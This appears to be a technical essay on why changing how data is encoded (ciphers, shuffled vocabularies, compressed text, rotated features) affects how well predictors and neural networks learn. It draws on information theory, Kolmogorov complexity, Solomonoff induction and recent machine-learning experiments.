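A swap hurts prediction unusually badly because it makes the predictor assign high probability to wrong outcomes. Many ciphers make text look more like gibberish, and a predictor that spreads its probabilities widely on gibberish will do little worse than no model.

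### Allowing for the other code

A learner can avoid most of this loss if it uses predictors for both codes from the start. Let *P*₁ be the predictor for the original code and *P*₂ the predictor for the swapped one. The learner predicts with the equal mixture *M*(*x*) = ½*P*₁(*x*) + ½*P*₂(*x*). Since *M*(*x*) is at least ½*P*₂(*x*), the mixture's code length for the entire message is at most one bit more than that of *P*₂. On 1,000 swapped symbols, *P*₂ averages 469 bits, the mixture at most 470, and *P*₁ 3,005.

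The mixture shifts its weights as it reads. If the first symbol is *b*, the loss is one bit, and the weight on the swapped code rises from 50% to 90%. A second *b* adds only 0.29 bits and raises the weight to 98.8%. If a learner initially gives the right predictor a weight of *w*, its total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, as Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. A weight of one in a thousand therefore limits the extra loss to about 10 bits. A weight of zero gives no such limit, and a fixed predictor effectively gives zero weight to every code but its own.

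The one-bit guarantee assumes that the whole message is in a single code. If the learner first reads 100 symbols in the original code, it gives that code so much weight that it needs roughly 100 swapped symbols to shift to the new one, and it uses about 250 extra bits in the process. A trained model is closer to this situation, since it has seen a great deal of data in the old code and none in the new one. To handle a change partway through, the learner must also include the hypothesis that the code changes at some point. If it spreads half its initial weight evenly over 1,000 possible times for the change, it uses at most 11 extra bits.

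### Ciphers and shuffled vocabularies

A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Suppose an ideal learner knows the statistics of English perfectly but doesn't know which key the writer used. If it starts by giving every key the same weight, its total loss over the text is at most log₂(26!) = 88.4 bits, or about 11 bytes, more than if it knew the key, however long the text is.

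A common textbook estimate is that English carries about 1.5 bits of information per letter, given enough context. Random letters carry log₂(26) = 4.7 bits each, so English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. Encoding a thousand letters would then take 1,500 bits for a reader with the key, at most 1,588 for the ideal learner, and 4,700 with no model.

We can also calculate how much ciphertext it takes to identify the message. Deciphering *N* letters with a wrong key produces roughly random letters, which look like English with probability about 2^(−3.2*N*). There are 2^88.4 keys, so the expected number of wrong keys that give plausible English is about 2^(88.4 − 3.2*N*). This falls to one when *N* = 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters.

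This number is called the unicity distance, and the general formula comes from Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Shannon estimated about 30 letters for this cipher, but wrongly took the base-10 logarithm of 26! to be about 20. The correct value is about 27, as Diffie's *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015) points out when discussing an earlier version of the work. With this correction and Shannon's lower estimate of redundancy, 0.7 decimal digits or 2.3 bits per letter, the answer would be 38 letters. Both figures fit Shannon's remark that 15 letters usually leave many possible solutions and 50 usually leave one.

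The two calculations are closely related because, on average, the learner's excess code length after any amount of ciphertext equals the number of bits it has learned about the key. Most of the excess therefore builds up early in the text, when each new letter helps fill in the table, and almost none is added later. If *q* and *z* have not appeared after 28 letters, the learner may already know the message but still need a few extra bits to encode those letters when they appear.

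The same reasoning applies to a language model's vocabulary. There are 50,000! ways to shuffle 50,000 tokens, so a learner that gives every shuffle equal weight loses at most about 708,000 bits, or 89 kilobytes, compared with one that knows the shuffle. Over a billion tokens of text, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per token. A short prompt would use only a small part of the mapping between original and shuffled tokens, but the loss per token could be far higher. A prompt of 2,000 tokens contains at most 2,000 different ones, and identifying each could add up to 15.6 bits.

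### Why these are not forecasts for trained networks

The figures of 88.4 and 708,000 bits are upper limits on what an ideal learner would lose. A real network could lose much more. Reaching the first limit by brute force would require updating the probabilities of 4 × 10²⁶ keys after every letter, and a network may not learn a shortcut that works as well. Shannon treated whether a cryptogram has a unique solution separately from how much work it takes to find that solution. A network could also lose less than 88.4 bits if its training data included many examples of the particular cipher, because it would then start by giving the right key a higher probability.

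How much prediction worsens also depends on whether the model keeps learning. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues distinguish two ways to compress a file with a neural network. One is to train the network beforehand and freeze its weights, so the decoder needs a copy of them. The other is to start with an untrained network and train it on the file during compression. The decoder can repeat this training as it recovers the file, so it doesn't need a copy of the trained weights. If the untrained network starts with random embeddings, shuffling the vocabulary should make no difference on average, because the network hasn't learned anything about any token yet. In a frozen network, shuffling separates every token from the embedding it was given in training. Later experiments with shuffled embeddings test how much of the lost accuracy a pretrained network can recover.

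Lossless changes can affect how well a network predicts in ways that the entropy doesn't reflect, even when the network trains from scratch on each code. Delétang and colleagues trained transformers, the usual kind of network for language, on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia with several tokenizers. They measured how far each network could compress a gigabyte that included the training text. A network with 200,000 weights compressed the gigabyte to 22.9% of its original size when it read single characters, and to 19.3% with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. A network with 38 million weights did better with characters, reaching 6.4%, compared with 9.0% with tokens. These figures leave out the size of the network.

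In theory, the tokenizer should make no difference, because it shortens the text but makes each token harder to predict, and the two effects cancel out. In these tests, which code worked better depended on the size of the network, so there may be no single best code for all learners. This is largely because of limits on computation, which entropy ignores.

### Re-encoding in Kolmogorov's theory

So far, the learner has had a list of possible codes. Kolmogorov complexity removes the need for a list by measuring how complicated a re-encoding is. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a thousand 9s in a row, which a very short program can print. A random thousand-digit number, by contrast, has no description much shorter than itself.

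The length *K* of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language or, formally, on the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that their values of *K* differ by at most *c* for every string. This is because the shortest program for *x* on *U* will also run on *V* if an interpreter for *U* is put in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever *x* is.

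A similar argument covers re-encodings. If *φ* is a computable function, then

*K*(*φ*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*φ*) + O(1),

because one way to print *φ*(*x*) is to run the shortest program for *x* and then apply *φ* to the result. The O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on *x* or *φ*. If *φ* is invertible, we can also get back from *φ*(*x*) to *x* by encoding every possible string until one of them matches. So the complexities of the original and the recoded string differ by at most *K*(*φ*) plus a constant. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but *K* counts only the length of the program.

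For a random letter cipher, *K*(*φ*) is about 88 bits plus a constant. For a shift along the alphabet, it is under 5 bits plus a constant, because there are only 25 shifts. For most shuffles of 50,000 tokens, it is around 708,000 bits. But researchers usually generate a shuffle with a standard random-number program and a short starting number, or seed, so its complexity is only the length of the program and the seed, perhaps a few thousand bits. A learner with unlimited computing power could exploit this, but a trained network almost certainly could not.

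### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that extends the two-code mixture to every computable predictor. Each predictor gets a weight of about 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the length of its program, so shorter programs count for more. The mixture's code length therefore exceeds that of any computable predictor by less than the length of that predictor's shortest program, as Young (2026) explains in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*.

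This is why a simple re-encoding does it little harm. A program for predicting the old code, combined with a description of the re-encoding, predicts the new code. The guarantee for English enciphered with *g* is therefore weaker than the guarantee for plain English by at most *K*(*g*) bits plus a constant.

The guarantee improves further when the ideal predictor has already seen a lot of plain English. Hutter bounds the errors still to come after *n* observations using the complexity of the true source given everything observed so far, plus *K*(*n*). In one example, the data repeats a single picture that takes a million bits to describe. The bound that ignores past data allows about a million errors, but after one picture the bound on future errors is a small constant, since the predictor only has to learn that the picture repeats. Likewise, a predictor that has seen enough English should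 mainly have to learn the cipher and when it started. A start time that is easy to describe adds less to the bound, so after a long run of identical symbols, Solomonoff's predictor assigns slightly more probability to a change at symbol number 2²⁰ than at a typical number of similar size.

A frozen network has no comparable guarantee. If it didn't use its context, like the fixed predictor in the two-symbol case, it would keep losing the same 2.5 bits per symbol. Language models do use their context, and Delétang and colleagues found that compression mostly improved as a model with fixed parameters processed more of a 2,048-byte sequence. But nothing ensures that a language model gives every simple re-encoding a reasonable weight.

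Some researchers have proposed that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Young objects that this comparison leaves out training, because Solomonoff's predictor has no separate way to learn from a data set before it begins a new sequence. Young's version keeps weights on many universal machines and updates them as it sees examples, which makes it equivalent to Solomonoff's predictor on a new machine better suited to the data. Similarly, training a network on English can be thought of as giving it a language in which English is easy to describe. But Young's predictor never reduces the weight of any universal machine to zero, so it can always recover from a change in representation, whereas a network may not be able to.

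Neither Solomonoff's predictor nor Young's can run on a real computer, because both require running infinitely many programs, some of which never stop. Young also cites an argument by Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. The theory therefore shows that a predictor need not require much more data after the re-encoding, but it does not provide a practical way to achieve this.

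### Which code counts as simple?

The guarantees also contain a constant that depends on the universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, some machine gives it a complexity of 1, because the machine's designer can build the string in. They also show that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, so we have to choose an encoding before we can use the theory to calculate how much a change of encoding matters.

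Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examine how much harm a bad choice of universal machine can do. They accept that prediction works on any universal machine, in that changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. But if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than *m* bits, the guarantee allows at least *m* errors, so it doesn't rule out getting all of the first *m* symbols wrong. A designer can make this happen for any *m* by choosing a machine with no short programs.

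Their main results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions, and show that a bad prior can do much more harm there than in prediction. They construct a prior under which the agent expects zero reward forever if it ever departs from an arbitrary policy. As long as the policy's expected reward isn't close to zero, the agent sticks to it and never gets the evidence that would correct this expectation. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees what comes next regardless of what it predicted.

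The constant can easily be larger than the quantity we care about. Twenty-eight letters of ciphertext occupy only 132 bits, and an interpreter that translates between two machines could take thousands. Hutter acknowledges that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary. His remedy is to put all our scientific knowledge in front of the sequence, so that the input is long and the choice of machine matters less. This seems reasonable, but it relies on past data to decide what counts as simple, and that data is in the old code.

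Another response is to allow only "natural" machines, which have no built-in bias towards complicated strings. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if an agreed reference machine can run its programs with a short interpreter. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

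The calculation of 88.4 bits for a letter cipher has no unknown constant, because it starts from an explicit list of keys and gives them equal weight. But even equal weights depend on how we describe the possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine drawing 1,000 balls, each black or white, from an urn. We could treat every total number of black balls from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely, or every sequence of 1,000 colours. Suppose the first 999 balls are all black. Under the first assumption, if all orders are also equally likely for each total, the chance that the last ball is black is 1,000/1,001. Under the second, it is still one half, and a learner with that prior could never use earlier draws to predict later ones.

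The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after *t*.

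Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words the speaker starts with, so the time in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is more complicated than "green". Suppose "bleen" applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, and that definition also mentions a time.

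If we know when each emerald was examined, we can re-encode descriptions from one vocabulary into the other by swapping the words after *t*. A machine with "green" and "blue" built in needs extra bits to describe the change at *t* if emeralds are grue, while a machine with "grue" and "bleen" built in needs them if emeralds are green. Both hypotheses predict the same observations until *t*, so evidence gathered before then can't change their relative weights. The invariance theorem ensures that a learner with the wrong vocabulary would soon correct itself after *t*, but it doesn't determine which colour to expect at *t*.

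Goodman argued that we should prefer "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions, a history he called entrenchment. The preference therefore depends on how a vocabulary has been used, not on its logical form. Similarly, a trained network predicts better in the old code because it was trained on that code. A network trained from the start on ciphered text would do worse on plain English.

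## Why are some encodings harder to learn than others?

Entropy stays the same under any re-encoding, and Kolmogorov complexity barely changes under a simple one, but neither measure accounts for computing time. Real learners have limited computing time, and their design makes some patterns easier to find than others. A network trained from scratch on a new encoding can therefore do badly even if the encoding preserves all the information in the data.

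### Usable information

In Shannon's theory, the information an input carries about a label is what an ideal predictor could get from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal predictor with the best one from a limited set *V*, called a predictive family. *V* might contain every linear model, or every network of a certain size. Each member takes an input *x*, or no input, and returns probabilities for the label *y*. The family must also allow a predictor to ignore its input.

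Let *H*_V(*Y* | *X*) be the average log loss of the best member of *V* when it sees the input, and *H*_V(*Y*) the lowest average loss without the input. The usable information, or predictive *V*-information, is the difference:

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible function, *V*-information equals Shannon's mutual information, which no invertible map can change. If *V* contains only linear models with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, it equals the variance that linear regression explains, up to a constant factor.

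When the model family is limited, an invertible map can reduce the usable information to zero. Take the two fair coin flips *a* and *b* again, with *a* as the label, and let *V* be logistic regression. If the code lists *a* and then *b*, logistic regression can read off the label, so the usable information is one bit. Suppose a new code instead records whether the two coins differ (1 if they do, 0 if not) and then lists *b*.

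| *a*, *b* | Label | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 01 |

The label is now 1 exactly when the two new bits differ. Neither bit alone helps predict the label, and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the bits, can do no better than answer 50% every time. The usable information is therefore zero, although anyone can recover *a* from the table. If we add a third column that records whether the new bits differ, logistic regression can again use the full bit of information.

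Under the data processing inequality in Shannon's theory, no computation on an input can increase the information it carries about a label. Computation can increase usable information, however, and Xu and colleagues argue that this is why it helps for a network to turn raw pixels into features.

Under this definition, re-encoding the data can't reduce usable information if, for every predictor *f* in *V*, the predictor that first decodes and then applies *f* is also in *V*. For example, swapping the order of the two coins is harmless to logistic regression, which only has to swap its weights, even though the swap ruined the fixed first-bit predictor. Usable information therefore measures how well a learner could do after retraining on the new code if it found the best predictor in *V*, not how many examples it would need to find that predictor.

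### Encryption

A good cipher is the extreme case. Xu and colleagues imagine messages encrypted with RSA, a common system in which the encryption key is public. Someone with unlimited computing time could recover every message, so the ciphertext carries as much Shannon information about any label as the plain text. But if *V* contains the kinds of functions that analyse ordinary language, the ciphertext has almost no usable information.

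This example assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are fast to compute but that no fast algorithm can invert more than a negligible fraction of the time. ("Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length.) Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle an open problem by showing that P ≠ NP. If they do exist, some encodings keep all the information in a message but make practically none of it usable by any fast learner. RSA needs the further assumption that its own function is one-way.

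Encryption would still cost Solomonoff's ideal predictor little, because the program and the key are short.

Networks can fail on codes that are far easier to break. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that smaller differences in difficulty, such as that between problems that take quadratic time and those that take somewhat longer, may matter more for machine learning. A transformer performs a fixed number of steps for each token, so it may be unable to carry out a decoding procedure that needs more steps in sequence unless it can write out intermediate results.

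### Noise and learnable structure

Data can be hard to predict because a learner can find nothing in it, or because it contains patterns that take a lot of work to find. Finzi and colleagues separate the two. They consider every program that can compute probabilities for the data within a time limit *T*, and pick the one that minimises

length of the program + average code length of the data.

The length of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure a learner with that much time can extract. The average code length that remains is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to such a learner.

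Time-bounded entropy can be far larger than Shannon entropy. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy for a fast learner is nearly a million bits. Its epiplexity is close to zero, because the learner can do no better than a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely. This result also assumes that one-way functions exist.

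For re-encodings, Finzi and colleagues prove a time-limited counterpart of Kolmogorov's bound. Let *M*_T be the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Then

*M*_T′(*g*(*X*)) ≤ *M*_T(*X*) + |*g*⁻¹| + *c*,

where |*g*⁻¹| is the length of a program for the translation map, *c* is a constant and *T*′ is *T* plus the time the translation takes. A new code is therefore cheap to handle if the translation map is both short and fast. Kolmogorov's bound needs only a short program for *encoding*, because it ignores the time that decoding takes. With a time limit, a code that is trivial to write may still be very hard to read.

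One experiment tested this by changing the order of the data, which is a re-encoding that anyone can undo. Rule 30 is a simple procedure that updates each cell in a row of 0s and 1s based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Researchers believe it is hard to run backwards. A transformer given the starting row first and then the row after eight steps reached the lowest possible loss. With the rows in the opposite order, the loss stayed above that minimum.

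A network can also learn more from data in a harder order. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position in FEN, or as the position followed by the moves. The moves determine the position, but working out the moves from the position requires a lot of inference. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised its epiplexity, which they estimated from how much the loss fell during training. After fine-tuning, the two networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained with the position first was much better at judging how far ahead a player was. Finzi and colleagues think it had to learn more about the board to predict the data in the harder order. They caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure a network learns will be useful for a particular task.

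### Training on compressed text

*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (Lester et al., 2024) is perhaps the clearest test of whether networks can learn from information that is present but awkwardly encoded. A language model with 3 million weights predicted web text one byte at a time, and an arithmetic coder used its probabilities to compress the text into a string of bits. Lester and colleagues cut the string into 8-bit tokens and trained larger networks, with 25 million to 2 billion weights, to predict the next token.

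At every size, the larger networks learned nothing and gave all 256 tokens about the same probability. The compressed text still had patterns to learn, because the compression was far from perfect; perfectly compressed text would look random. The compression used 1.46 bits per byte of text, whereas the best network in the study, trained on ordinary tokens, needed only 0.87, so roughly 40% of the compressed bits were redundant.

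Lester and colleagues then replaced the small model with a fixed table of how often each byte occurs. This coder ignores context, so it removes none of the regularities of spelling, grammar or topic. It used 4.62 bits per byte, which means more than 80% of its output was redundant, but the networks still predicted no better than chance.

The obstacle therefore seems to be the coding procedure. The meaning of the next eight bits depends on exactly where the coder's interval lies, which in turn depends on all the text so far. To check whether a network could follow this, Lester and colleagues trained one to decompress. It got 76.98% of the bytes right, but a network that never saw the compressed version got 76.86% by predicting English. A network trained to compress got 1.7% of the tokens right. The networks could memorise small samples of compressed text after seeing them repeatedly, but this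 didn't help with new text.

Restarting the coder and the small model every 16 bits made learning possible. Each block can then be decoded on its own. In the best version, each block was a single token from a vocabulary of 65,536. Frequent restarts make the compression less efficient, but a token still covered about 5.3 bytes of text on average, compared with 4.3 for a standard tokenizer. The largest network reached 0.94 bits per byte, better than a network of the same size trained on raw bytes and close to the 0.87 reached with ordinary tokens.

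Longer blocks were harder to learn. With 64-bit blocks, each eight tokens long, the network learned to predict the first token, then the second and third, but its accuracy declined beyond about 32 bits. With 128-bit blocks, it learned almost nothing.

Lester and colleagues argue that a token is hard to learn from when it has no stable meaning. When text is encoded in blocks of two tokens, token 151 always stands for text beginning with "le" if it comes first in the block, but it can stand for many unrelated pieces of text if it comes second. Under plain arithmetic coding, changing the first word of a sentence changes the tokens throughout the rest of it, whereas with a standard tokenizer only the tokens for that word change.

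One comparison supports this explanation. In a small network, replacing the two 8-bit tokens in each block with one 16-bit token lowered the loss from 1.47 to 1.29 bits per byte, even though both versions trained on the same amount of text. Apparently it is enough for each token to always stand for the same text. The same text did not always produce the same tokens, however. One example sentence contains "elephants" three times, and the coder split the word differently each time. Lester and colleagues suspect that this is part of why ordinary tokens still worked better.

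Token frequencies may matter as well as token meanings. The output of plain arithmetic coding was nearly indistinguishable from random bits by simple statistics, whereas the 16-bit blocks had more uneven token frequencies, which might have helped the networks start learning. These networks were small by current standards, but Lester and colleagues doubted that larger ones would suddenly succeed on the plain version.

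### Learning from a mixture of codes

Compressed data can be useful for training even if the network will only be used on raw data. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Python programs, with 90% of the samples compressed, 10% left as raw bytes, and a marker showing the format of each. They then tested the networks on raw bytes alone. Because compressed samples are shorter, a network can process about three times as many of them as raw samples with the same amount of computation.

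Their two main compressors were an ordinary tokenizer and a neural compressor similar to the one Lester and colleagues built, with frequent restarts. The table gives the percentage of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval-Plus that each network solved on its first attempt. Each network trained on 100 billion symbols, whether bytes or tokens.

| Weights | Raw bytes only | 90% tokenizer | 90% neural compressor |
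|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.9 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.3 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| 4 billion | 22.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| 7 billion | 23.8 | 26.2 | 26.8 |
| 14 billion | 24.4 | 30.5 | 29.9 |

Replacing most of the raw data with compressed data hurt the smallest networks but helped the largest, which did slightly better than a network of the same size trained and run on ordinary tokens (29.3%). The tokenizer mixture and raw bytes differed by only six problems at 0.5 billion weights and ten at 14 billion. On a second set of problems, the largest networks showed a similar advantage, 49.5% against 42.1%, but the gap at 0.5 billion weights was just half a point. The advantage at large sizes is therefore better supported than the harm at small ones.

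The mixture can help only if what a network learns from compressed programs carries over to raw ones. This didn't happen with gzip. Among networks with 1.5 billion weights, every mixture that included gzip did worse than raw bytes alone. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the characters in their samples and measured how much the compressed versions changed. The tokenizer's output changed little, the neural compressor's changed more, and gzip's changed a great deal. Lester and colleagues had also found gzip hard to learn from. Their networks learned something from it, but did worse in bits per byte than the 3-million-weight model they used for compression.

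Gzip is also fully reversible, whereas the neural compressor in this study was not. The neural compressor gave some pieces of code the same compressed form, usually when they differed only in a few characters at the end, such as spaces or line breaks. Yet its output worked well for training, while gzip's was useless. Whether similar programs had similar encodings mattered more than whether the encoding preserved every byte.

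The networks also did not need to be good at translating between the codes. Zheng and colleagues trained one network with 1.5 billion weights on compressed and raw versions of the same programs, paired side by side throughout training. Given a compressed solution to a problem, it produced a correct raw version 96.3% of the time. Another network, trained on such pairs only early on, did so 45.7% of the time but solved slightly more problems without help (20.7% against 17.0%). This comparison is not entirely fair, because showing every program twice left the first network with fewer different programs to learn from.

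### Learners with no preferred code

Some learners do equally well on a whole set of codes by design. Suppose we apply the same map *g* to every training input and every test input. If the learner's predictions come out the same as before, it is equivariant under *g*. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, write this as

*A*(*g*(*S*))(*g*(*x*)) = *A*(*S*)(*x*),

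where *A*(*S*) is the predictor that the learning algorithm *A* produces from the training set *S*, and *g*(*S*) is the same set with recoded inputs and the original labels. If the algorithm starts from random weights, the two sides need only have the same probability distribution.

The map might be a permutation, which reorders inputs such as the pixels of an image. It might also be a rotation, which replaces the inputs with weighted mixtures of them while keeping distances and angles the same.

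In a fully connected network, every input feeds into every unit of the first layer. Such a network is equivariant under rotations if it starts from random Gaussian weights and trains by ordinary gradient descent. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so rotating the weights along with the inputs leaves the sum unchanged. The starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and each training step preserves the match between the rotated and unrotated versions. Adam, a popular training method, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which breaks the symmetry under rotations but not under permutations. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across an image, so it depends on which pixels are neighbours and has neither symmetry.

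Li and colleagues prove that these symmetries can make learning much slower. In one of their tasks, each image is a strip of *d* pixels, all black except for two white ones. The label depends on whether the white pixels are next to each other or have one black pixel between them. A convolutional network can learn this rule perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability, however long the strip is. Any permutation-equivariant learner needs at least *d*/10 examples to reduce its average error to 25%, which means at least 100 examples for a strip of 1,000 pixels.

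Suppose pixels 8 and 9 were black in every training image. Swapping them changes nothing in the training set, but it turns a test image with white pixels at 7 and 8 into one with white pixels at 7 and 9. An equivariant learner has to make the same prediction for both images, but their labels are different, so it must get one wrong.

The gap is larger for rotations. The inputs in this task are random Gaussian numbers, and the label says whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. To get below a certain fixed error, a rotation-equivariant learner needs a number of examples that grows with *d*², where *d* is the number of inputs, while the number a convolutional network needs doesn't depend on *d*.

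A rotation-equivariant learner would do equally well on any rotated version of this task, so it has to learn from the examples which version it has. Specifying a rotation takes about *d*²/2 numbers, and each yes-or-no label provides at most one bit. As with the swapped coins, the inputs don't help, because Gaussian data has the same distribution after any rotation.

These are artificial tasks, chosen to suit convolutional networks. The convolutional networks again did considerably better when Li and colleagues used real photographs, but the labels were still artificial, based on whether the red or green values had the larger sum of squares.

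### Rotating a table

In tables, the useful structure is usually in the individual columns. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared neural networks with decision-tree methods such as random forests on 45 tables, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main tests. They tried about 400 settings per table for each method, and the tree methods did better on average.

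One experiment applied random rotations to the features of classification datasets with numerical columns. Only the ResNet, a fully connected network with shortcuts between layers, kept its accuracy. The tree-based models lost so much accuracy that every neural network tested overtook them.

A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, for example by whether a patient's age is above 65. After a rotation, every column is a mixture of age, weight and all the other variables. The split at 65 becomes a slanted boundary, which the tree can only approximate with a long series of small steps. Rotation also mixes useless columns into all the others. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, accuracy fell less.

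The ResNet's rotation invariance was therefore a weakness on the original tables, because it gained nothing from the data already being sorted into meaningful columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite Andrew Ng's 2004 proof that, in the worst case, the number of examples a rotationally invariant learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

Trees no longer have a clear lead on small tables. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables, reads the labelled rows of a new table in its context and predicts the remaining labels without further training. In 2025, its developers reported in *Nature* that a newer version beat all earlier methods by a wide margin on tables with up to 10,000 rows, a claim quoted in *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025). *TabPFN* (2022) repeated the rotation test on the first version and found that it was less sensitive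 to rotation than boosted trees but still did better on the original columns. This suggests that a network can learn a preference for meaningful columns from its training data, even if its designers don't build one in.

The scale of a column also barely affects models of this kind, because they standardise each column before using it. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026) found that taking logarithms of the columns in a table of chemicals changed the accuracy of TabPFN's second version only from 83.90% to 83.92%. This insensitivity is useful when the scale is arbitrary, such as a choice between grams and kilograms, but harmful when the scale is meaningful.

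Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RoFE*, found such a case when they used a similar model, TabICL, to classify images. An image network had turned each picture into hundreds of numbers, too many columns for TabICL, so they started from an existing method that first reduces the number of columns with principal component analysis. The images vary more along some of the new columns than others, and the columns with the least variation are mostly noise when there are few examples. TabICL then rescales every column to the same spread, which removes these differences in variation and amplifies the noise. If there are *n* labelled images and the method keeps all *n* − 1 components, the labelled images end up exactly equally far apart, whatever they show.

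Qiao and colleagues' remedy was a random rotation, which mixes the columns so that they all have nearly the same spread before they are standardised. Standardising them then does little damage. With 25 labelled images per class, the rotation raised the average AUROC over 24 tasks from 0.720 to 0.748, compared with 0.740 for a linear classifier. The gain disappeared when all the labelled images were available. Keeping the original spreads without a rotation helped little. Qiao and colleagues point out that the rotation also moves information into correlations between columns, which TabICL can use.

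### What indifference costs

How hard an encoding is to learn from depends on the model. Rotation hurt the trees because it mixed columns that were each meaningful, but it helped TabICL because it moved information out of the one place where TabICL could not use it.

A learner that treats many encodings alike has to find out from the data which one was used. In the tasks that Li and colleagues constructed, the number of labelled examples this took grew with *d* for permutations and with *d*² for rotations. The number can be much lower if the inputs have recognisable structure. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so one could probably work out much of the layout of shuffled photographs without any labels. Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks*, gave TabPFN handwritten digits, small photographs, and French and German words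 as tables, without indicating which pixels or letters were adjacent. In some cases, it was about as accurate as methods designed for those kinds of data.

A learner strongly biased toward one encoding avoids this problem as long as the data uses that encoding. If the encoding changes, it can do worse than a learner with no such bias, even if it is retrained from scratch, as the trees did on the rotated tables.

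## Does what a model learned from text carry over to images and sound?

In compression tests, small language models trained on text failed to predict pixels and sound waves well, but some very large ones did surprisingly well despite their strong bias toward text. These tests measure whether what a model learns from one kind of data helps it predict another. They don't involve a representation change as defined here, because no map turns an encyclopedia article into a photograph. Asking a model the same question in words and in pictures comes closer to a representation change, and current models are still less accurate on the picture version.

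### Compressing images with a text model

Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained on websites, books and code, to compress images and audio. They cut photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels and read each patch row by row as 2,048 bytes, one per pixel. They also cut audiobook recordings into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla accepts only text, so they halved each byte to fit the 128 codes of ASCII and gave the model the resulting characters. Halving drops one bit per byte, which they stored separately and counted in the compressed size. An arithmetic coder used the model's probabilities to compress the characters.

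According to the paper's summary, Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG on the images and 30.3% for FLAC on the speech. The paper's detailed results give Chinchilla 48.0% and 21.0% instead, which are still lower than the figures for PNG and FLAC. The table uses the detailed results, in which every compressor works on 2,048-byte pieces and the size of the models isn't counted.

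| Compressor | Wikipedia | Speech | Images | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1% | 38.5% | 68.6% | 100.1% |
| PNG | 80.6% | 37.6% | 61.7% | 103.2% |
| FLAC | 88.9% | 30.3% | 60.9% | 107.2% |
| Transformer, 0.2 million weights | 30.9% | 146.6% | 194.0% | 195.5% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 228.2% | 215.8% | 224.0% |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3% | 24.9% | 62.2% | 108.8% |
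| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 21.0% | 48.0% | 100.8% |

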